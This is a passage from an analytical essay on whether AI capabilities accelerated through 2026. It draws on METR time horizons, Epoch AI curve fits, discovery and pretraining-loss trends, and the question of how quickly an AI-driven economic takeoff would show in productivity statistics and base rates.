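That speed-up also predicted the growth in later models' time horizons much better than the long-run trend did. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it mentioned that progress might have accelerated in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* calls this "pretty speculative" because only six models supported it. METR (2026) reported that time horizons grew about sixfold over the next nine months. The long-run doubling time of seven months predicts 2.4-fold growth over that period, while a doubling time of three to five months predicts between 3.5-fold and eightfold growth.

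Errors in the human working times do not explain the speed-up either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling times, but the analysis could not test for this.

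In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling mistake, and it says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. Even if the error had grown from zero to 20% over two years, removing it would only lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 92 days.

A more serious doubt concerns the scale. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, models should pass through it quickly even if they improve at a steady pace. The leading models passed through it just when growth seemed to speed up. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling time of about 80 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling time of about 113 days. Each doubling time is calculated from only two uncertain measurements, but they suggest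 that the scale explains part of the 89-day figure and that growth outside the flat stretch was still faster than the old trend.

The tasks then became too easy to settle the question. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A model that completes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its horizon. The longest tasks were also the least well measured, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The least reliable data points were thus the latest ones, which strongly influence any test for a recent break in the trend.

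The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced on 20 November 2026 allow another check. Extending the trends for a year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives about 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days and 92 hours with 89 days. The best models could now complete tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week, which is closest to the middle forecast. If the best model came out two months before the update, its horizon lies between the two faster forecasts for that date. This is further evidence against the 196-day trend, but it isn't decisive, because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and starting from 729 minutes the 196-day trend also reaches 44 hours in a year. The update also changed the tasks again, so the new horizons may not be on quite the same scale.

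### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used prediction as its main test. It used four measures: METR's time horizon, on a log scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score; an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests; and another it built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the time in years and the other letters are constants.

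| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | may jump and change slope |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two if BIC prefers a break | may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
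| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

These formulas describe the logarithm of the time horizon, so the single line represents exponential growth and the exponential curve represents much faster growth. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train this skill by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

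Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measured the curve's errors in predicting later models, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also repeated the comparison after dropping individual models, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repetitions.

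On the three measures other than WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single line from 2023. Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models, so a jump alone would not explain the speed-up. The result held whether the data included only record-setting models or all the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

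WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its data best. Epoch AI points out that this benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures are not fully independent evidence, since they consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

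Epoch AI could not determine the exact form of the growth, because several accelerating curves predicted each measure about equally well. Curves that nearly match over the past data can still diverge later. Suppose a score rises by 8 points a year for 21 months and then by 16 points a year for another 21 months. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 1.3 points of these two lines throughout, less than the usual difference between competing models. A year after the data end, the quadratic is 6.5 points above the second line, extended at the same slope, and after two years it is 16 points above.

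A break in the best score across all companies can hide what happened at each one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break in ECI was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then took the lead. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their slope similarly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not double its pace twice, and it would be a mistake to treat the second break as the start of a series of accelerations. nostalgebraist thinks it may be the same advance in reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic later. That seems plausible, though similar slopes are weak evidence of a similar cause.

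Anthropic's acceleration may also be partly a jump. METR plotted the company's internal version of ECI, including some unreleased models, and drew a recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the lines and found that a jump at the first of the large Mythos models fits quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. METR had ruled out a jump alone. There are too few models since the break to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

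### Have discoveries sped up?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, with data to August 2026, looks for changes of slope in what people and AI together have discovered, whereas benchmarks measure what AI can do in tests. It tests every series for a break in January 2026, which avoids the problem of searching for a date in each one.

The sharpest rise was in reported software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit:

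| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Rise in yearly rate | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11-fold | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5-fold | 1% |

Noise can't explain increases this large, but a rise in reports could come from more searching as well as from better tools. METR mentions heavy spending on AI searches as one possible cause. Reports of more severe flaws generally rose less, though at cURL the share rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. Attackers' known use of vulnerabilities grew by only 10% in one database in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly listed vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Some of that gap may close later, because attacks often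 come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that count doesn't measure discoveries. Lists of open problems are better evidence because others chose the problems beforehand. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians settled 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list, just under two a year. By August 2026, they and AI systems had settled two more and half of another. Even if we count the half as a whole, this is only weak evidence of a change, because at the old rate there was about a 10% chance of three or more solutions in those seven months.

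Other lists had too few solved problems to show whether progress had sped up. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by August 2026, a rate of one in 26 years. Even if the rate had risen tenfold in January 2026, there would have been an 80% chance of no new solution by August, so the lack of one was almost no evidence against a speed-up.

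New results made this interpretation outdated within months. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. On October 26 it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The Yang–Mills result is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is on the Millennium list and the older lists of David Hilbert and Stephen Smale, but its proof should count as one discovery, not three. At a rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of any Millennium problem being solved in a given four months is 1.3%. These results make an acceleration in mathematics hard to doubt.

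METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, where people compete to make a program faster or a solution better. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from software improvements since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. The best known bound on how quickly computers can multiply very large matrices has hardly moved since 2010. Competitions to train small neural networks quickly included some AI contributions, but these were not unusually large. Two other series have too few data points to judge. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, reports its speed only once a year, so a gain in 2026 would not yet appear, and the Hutter Prize for compressing text had no new record since October 2023.

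METR called this a puzzle, because researchers had reported many AI-driven optimizations. It suggested, among other things, that AI companies were improving their training methods and keeping the results secret. In November, OpenAI published data directly relevant to this.

### A sevenfold faster fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

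OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for METR, fits a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of about four to ten times, according to METR's range as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

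The faster fall in loss is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the search for the date when the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.12 from February to November on the new trend, compared with less than 0.02 if the old trend had continued. This is more surprising given the usual scaling law, which describes loss as E + A·C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training and E, A and α are constants. If C grows exponentially, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the fall should gradually slow down.

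Cotra and Denain call the change "a very striking acceleration", but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that two years of ordinary progress may have arrived together. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied the research it had accumulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and that date matches the bend in the trend. OpenAI could then quickly add computing power to pretraining because it had plenty it had not yet used for that purpose. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR's post for omitting it.

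The flat years before the bend support gw's account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Dividing by a slope close to zero gives a large multiple, so a period of stalled pretraining can produce one by itself. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), from a Chinese outlet, gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Over those two and a half years, loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, and the pace since February is 2.7 times that average. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had already reached 0.876. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.067 a year, about three times the old trend instead of seven.

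A model released in November 2027 should have a loss of about 0.61 if the recent pace continues, or about 0.70 if the backlog is used up and the average pace returns. The unreleased model from November 2026 doesn't yet show which is happening. Its loss of 0.732 is what the steep line predicts for a model released about two months after Astra, but a backlog that is still running out would give the same result. I think delayed gains explain a large part of the bend, but the data don't show whether they explain all of it.

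The measurement itself may also have affected the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artifact, partly because newer models train more heavily on code and the test consists of code. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested the point about code on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Loss on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly, and his results hardly changed when he used one instead of another. Mowshowitz mentions that the figures may not correct for a change in how models divide text into pieces. That change came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it could distort the earlier slope but not cause a break in 2026.

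### Anthropic's curve, and indices without a break

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. The table gives some of its values, as reported by 机器之心, with scores on Anthropic's version of ECI where available. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so the levels of their curves are not comparable.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
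|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
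| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model.

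That comparison mixes two kinds of date. The public models are dated by their release, but the November model is not yet public, so its date is too early for a fair comparison. If it comes out in February 2027, the rate since Mythos Preview will be 0.030 a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. The starting point also has a large effect on the rate. Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview with the same loss, so starting from Fable 5 and keeping the November date raises the rate from 0.043 to 0.060 a year.

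Neither ECI nor METR's capability index, MCI, shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. There is good evidence that loss measures only part of what makes a model capable, which makes this mismatch less puzzling. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of ECI. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan cites this gap to argue against relying on loss alone to set limits on AI development. Ivanov estimates that in open models the index rises by 6.9 points a year even when loss stays the same, about half as fast as it rises for the best open models overall.

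In a note on 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason through a problem before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly flat, as happened at OpenAI before 2026. ECI and MCI let models write as much as is useful, so they reflect both this skill and improvements in loss, and the balance between the two has shifted over time. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

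The explanation requires that gains from longer outputs slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. Otherwise the two together should have pushed the indices above their trend. Such a slowdown is possible, but it needs separate evidence. One way to test the hypothesis is to compare models on tasks they must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores on those tasks should show a break in early 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish the date of a break.

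## How long a takeoff takes to show in economic statistics

If AI or another technology sets off a takeoff, meaning a lasting shift to much faster growth, the economy's output should eventually reflect it. The shift should show sooner if it is large and if growth normally varies little from year to year. Economists usually watch labor productivity, or output per hour of work, because unlike total output it doesn't rise merely when people work more hours.

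### The detection time for a rise in growth

Suppose yearly productivity growth varies around a known mean with a standard deviation s of 1.5 percentage points, and the mean then rises permanently by d points. If the years are independent, the average of n years has a standard error of s/√n. The rise is two standard errors clear of the old mean once d = 2s/√n, which gives

n = 4s²/d².

A 1-point rise in annual economic growth takes nine years to show in the statistics, while a 5-point rise shows in the first year because it is more than three times the normal variation.

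The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, but real data give a similar one. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) lists US growth rates as the statistics stood in January 2004. The standard deviation of those rates from 1990 to 2003 is 1.3 points, partly because growth sped up in the middle of the period. Without that speed-up it is about 1.1, which would cut the wait to detect a one-point rise to five years.

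The old mean is also uncertain in practice. If an analyst estimates it from m earlier years, the condition becomes d = 2s·√(1/n + 1/m), and the wait grows:

| Lasting rise in growth | Years, s = 1.5, old mean known | Years, s = 1.3, old mean known | Years, s = 1.3, old mean estimated from 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | 27 | never |
| 1 point | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 points | 3 | 2 | 2 |
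| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These waits are optimistic estimates. After nine years, a one-point rise has only an even chance of exceeding the threshold, and it takes 20 years for that chance to reach 84%. An analyst who doesn't know when the rise began also needs a higher threshold, the one for a trend break at an unknown date.

Only modest takeoffs therefore stay hidden for years. By the time a rise in growth is detectable, it has lifted the level of productivity by roughly n·d, or 4s²/d. With s = 1.5, that is 9% for a one-point rise and 18% for a half-point rise, so the slower takeoff changes the economy more before anyone can confirm it.

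A takeoff that will become very fast can still be hidden in the statistics while it is small, as a new disease can be hidden among a clinic's other fever cases. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in one year and its contribution doubles every year, it takes 4.9 years to reach 3 points, which is two standard deviations of annual growth. A year later, it adds 6 points.

### Recognizing the speed-up of the 1990s

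Economists now date the last big rise in US productivity growth to the mid-1990s. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run growth published at the time by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The last column of the table shows the growth rate for 1996 alone, as official statistics then reported it.

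| Start of | CBO | CEA | SPF | Growth in 1996, as then reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The estimates hardly moved until 1999 and then jumped in 2000. Forecasters were no quicker to recognize the slowdown of the 1970s. The CEA lowered its estimate from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues observe that both shifts were about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth. When d equals s, the formula gives a wait of four years, close to what forecasters needed in the 1990s.

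A simple rule reproduces the forecasters' behavior well. Each year, it moves the estimate of long-run growth by a fixed fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

After a lasting rise in growth, this rule's estimate takes almost six years to close half the gap to the new rate. Faster updating would have detected the speed-up sooner but also reacted more to random variation. When Edge and colleagues nearly doubled the fraction, the estimates swung more than the real forecasts did.

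Data revisions added to the delay. In January 1997 the statistics showed productivity growth of only 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, so growth seemed to be slowing. A forecaster who followed the data would have lowered the long-run estimate, as members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) did. Later revisions more than tripled the 1996 figure. When Edge and colleagues applied their rule to the revised data, the estimate rose gradually from 1.7% in 1995 to 1.9% in 2000, whereas with the data available at the time it fell to 1.0% in 1997 before reaching the same level in 2000.

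Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in how statisticians measured output. The change added 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth for 1987–1994 but only 0.2 for 1995–1998, so it raised estimates of long-run growth while slightly weakening the evidence that growth had accelerated. Even with data from 1948 to 2003, a standard test for a break in nonfarm productivity growth still gave a p-value of about 10%.

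Adding other data series can shorten the delay. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, combine productivity data with consumption and labor compensation, since growth theory implies that all three share a long-run trend. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), a model of this type detected the 1997 and 2005 shifts in productivity growth within about two years. The 1997 shift is a weak test, because Kahn and Rich already knew about it when they designed their method. The 2005 shift, a return to slow growth, is a better test. Professional forecasters were most optimistic about the fast period just before it ended, as the SPF's estimate had climbed to 2.6% only a year before the shift.

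### When did the Industrial Revolution begin?

Historians still disagree about the date and size of a much older takeoff, the Industrial Revolution. In the traditional account, economic growth began in Britain around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of British growth during this period. If output per person grew by 0.5% a year from 1780 to 1830 instead of 1%, and the 1830 level is unchanged, then the 1780 level must have been 28% higher. Britain was therefore richer in the mid-18th century than historians had thought, and some of its growth must have happened earlier.

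*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of sustained productivity growth in England to 1600. It uses total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor, land and capital don't explain. The paper estimates that this didn't grow before 1600, then grew by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

Their method needs only wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series of the period. When more people work the same land, each additional worker produces less, so wages fall. In logarithms,

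w = c − b·l + a,

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers, a productivity, and b and c constants. Once b is known, the data give a for every decade. To estimate b, Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. A fuller model, in which population also responds to wages, gives a similar value.

Wages and population give evidence for the starting date even without an estimate of b. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies that productivity was about the same too. After that, wages and population rose together, which can't happen in this model unless productivity grows. The method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output,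 which the researchers call a strong assumption for that era.

The size of the later acceleration depends more on the model. Steam power made land less important for production, because energy no longer had to come from crops and wood. If the model ignores this change, productivity growth appears to jump much more sharply in 1810.

The estimated growth rates have also changed between drafts, though the starting date has stayed at 1600. The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810. A 2023 draft gave 3% per decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% after that. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark showed it no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th.

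A statistician living through these events would have had little chance of noticing them. In 1600, growth rose from zero to 2% per decade, or 0.2% a year. If yearly growth had varied only as much as in the modern United States (s = 1.3), that rise would have taken about 170 years to show, and the further rise of 0.3 points around 1810 would have taken 75 years. Harvests probably made England's growth more variable than that, so both rises would have taken longer to show.

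### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A takeoff might show up in other economic changes before it shows up in the growth rate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposes several tests for such changes. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In the underlying model, labor and information capital, such as computers and software, produce all output. Information capital improves quickly and labor doesn't. Output then grows at a rate of

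α × (growth of effective capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labor),

where α is capital's share of income and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, labor becomes the bottleneck, α shrinks toward zero and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, α rises toward 1. Since the economy can invest part of its output in still more capital, growth then accelerates without limit.

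Nordhaus simulates an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%, and it is off the chart after about 70 years. The model implies signs to look for in US data:

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | ambiguous, close to 1 | |
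| Productivity growth rising | no, it peaked in the 1950s | |
| Capital's share of income rising | yes | about 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | no, the ratio fell slowly | |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | yes | more than a century away |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology, which would reveal hidden gains | no | |

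Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion in the published version (2021). According to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he also looked for faster wage growth and cheaper capital goods, but found that wage growth was slowing and that prices of capital other than computers were falling only slowly. One participant objects that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very specific model of technological change.

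The projected dates deserve less trust than the yes-or-no results. Nordhaus extrapolates the rise in capital's share of income in a straight line, at 0.47 percentage points a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labor's share in US nonfarm business fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Capital's share, the remaining 47.3%, would reach 80% in about 2096 at the same rate, so the record low hardly changes the forecast.

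But the model doesn't imply a straight line. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labor's grows a fifth as fast as the ratio of effective capital to labor. Capital's share would take 75 years to go from 47.3% to 80% if effective capital grew 10% a year relative to labor, and 25 years at 30%. A straight line therefore leaves out the acceleration that the test is meant to detect. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons, such as higher profits, and Nordhaus acknowledges that economists don't understand well why it has risen.

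### What US productivity data show in 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth, the most direct of Nordhaus's tests, looked stronger in 2026 than when he ran the test. Nonfarm productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. It grew 2.3% a year from the last quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) and 2.2% since 1947.

This is not yet clear evidence of a shift. With s = 1.3, the average over almost seven years has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the rise of 0.8 points is 1.6 standard errors, or 1.3 standard errors after allowing for uncertainty in the mean of the previous 12 years. The single quarter of 4.9% growth adds little evidence, because annualized quarterly rates vary about twice as much as yearly ones, which puts 4.9% only one standard deviation above the recent average. Over the year to the third quarter,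 productivity grew by 2.4%.

As in the 1990s, the data are still being revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised the figure in December because output had grown more than it had estimated. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that economists had expected 4.5%. In March the Bureau had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%, but it must have lowered that figure since, because it now describes 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020.

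The choice of series matters at least as much. Over the same year, productivity grew by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They consider generative AI's effect on total productivity small so far, and most firms were using it lightly or not at all. In an interview with 冯 (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the economist Jason Furman said AI may have added about half a percentage point to growth in total since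 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and rejects the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. It would take seven to ten years of statistics to confirm his forecast, but 10% growth would be obvious within a year.

A change can show up sooner in an individual industry's data than in data for the whole economy. Suppose growth rises by 10 percentage points in an industry that produces 6% of output. The whole economy's growth then rises by only 0.6 points, which takes 19 years to show when s = 1.3. The 10-point rise shows within a year in the industry's own data, even if the standard deviation there is 4 points. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that, since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy.

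### Is output the right thing to watch?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that economic output is a late and noisy indicator of an AI takeoff. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but after different delays, so either could come first.

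Growth may take longer because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors before a new ability raises output. An AI system could also be too expensive to replace millions of workers but cheap enough to help a small group gain political or military power, and governments might keep the best systems to themselves. Kokotajlo considers these arguments inconclusive and accepts that growth could speed up first.

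Kokotajlo's historical example is that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output still seemed to be on its old trend. One reply is that world output was the wrong series to watch, because growth in the leading countries was already unusual. Britain's population growth rose from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. But much of that increase was recovery from the plague, since England's population only regained its 1300 level in about 1630. The rise in productivity from 1600 is better evidence that growth came early. Nobody could have measured it at the time, however, so the example still supports Kokotajlo's view that output is a poor indicator.

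The best argument that a takeoff would show in economic statistics before AI can take control is that somewhat weaker AI should already be very valuable, and companies competing for customers have a strong incentive to sell it. For this reason, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, which would be obvious in the statistics. The dispute is therefore about whether businesses can put new AI to use faster than its abilities advance from valuable to dangerous.

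AI progress has so far been slow to show in economic statistics. By late 2026 AI systems could complete week-long tasks and had proved famous conjectures, but US productivity growth was still within its normal range. This is strong evidence against a large rise in productivity growth but very weak evidence against a small one. If growth had risen by 1 percentage point two years ago, there would be an 82% chance that the data still showed nothing unusual, compared with 98% if it hadn't risen at all. Seeing nothing unusual would therefore lower the odds of such a rise by only about a sixth. If growth had risen by 5 points, the chance of seeing nothing unusual would be about 0.03%.

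## How often early growth turns into a takeoff

A test can show that a series is probably rising, but most early rises never become takeoffs. To judge how likely a detected rise is to become one, a forecaster needs the base rate of takeoffs among comparable rises in other cases.

### False alarms when takeoffs are rare

Suppose 2% of early rises turn into takeoffs, and a test flags 80% of those takeoffs but also 5% of the other rises. Of 1,000 early rises, 20 turn into takeoffs, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. So only 16 of the 65 flagged rises, or about 25%, turn into takeoffs.

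The calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 16 times as likely for a takeoff as for any other rise (80% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:49 to 16:49. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 16 again, to 256:49, which is an 84% chance. With other base rates, the same alarms mean something quite different:

| Base rate | Chance of a takeoff after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
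|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 25% | 84% | 99% |

A second alarm from the same series adds less evidence than an independent alarm would, because the two tests share data. Suppose the clinic from the earlier sections tests for a rising trend after eight weekly counts, gets an alarm, and tests again after the ninth. Both tests use the first eight counts. If the errors are independent and of known size, the two estimated slopes have a correlation of √(504/720), or 0.84, where 504 and 720 are the values of n(n² − 1) for eight and nine weeks. With normally distributed errors, the second test then repeats about 54% of the false alarms and 98% of the correct ones. A second alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a takeoff by only 1.8, which raises the chance from 25% to 37%. An independent second alarm would raise it to 84%.

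Checking hospital admissions as well would guard against errors in the clinic's counts, but it wouldn't rule out a short-lived wave, which would raise both. The number of new towns the disease has reached is better evidence of lasting growth.

### Online cascades

A cascade forms when people pass a post on to others, who pass it on again. In 2012, Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein compared cascades in seven online domains, including a microblogging service and networked games. In all seven, the vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them.

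The base rate is much higher for cascades that have already grown. Justin Cheng and colleagues found in 2014 that about half of the Facebook photos that had reached a given number of reshares went on to double it. If that held at every size, half of the photos with 10 reshares would reach 20, but only about one in 1,000 would reach 10,000. The base rate for one more doubling therefore greatly overstates the chance that something will become huge. Unlike an established epidemic, a cascade that followed this rule would never become safe from dying out.

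### How often national economies speed up

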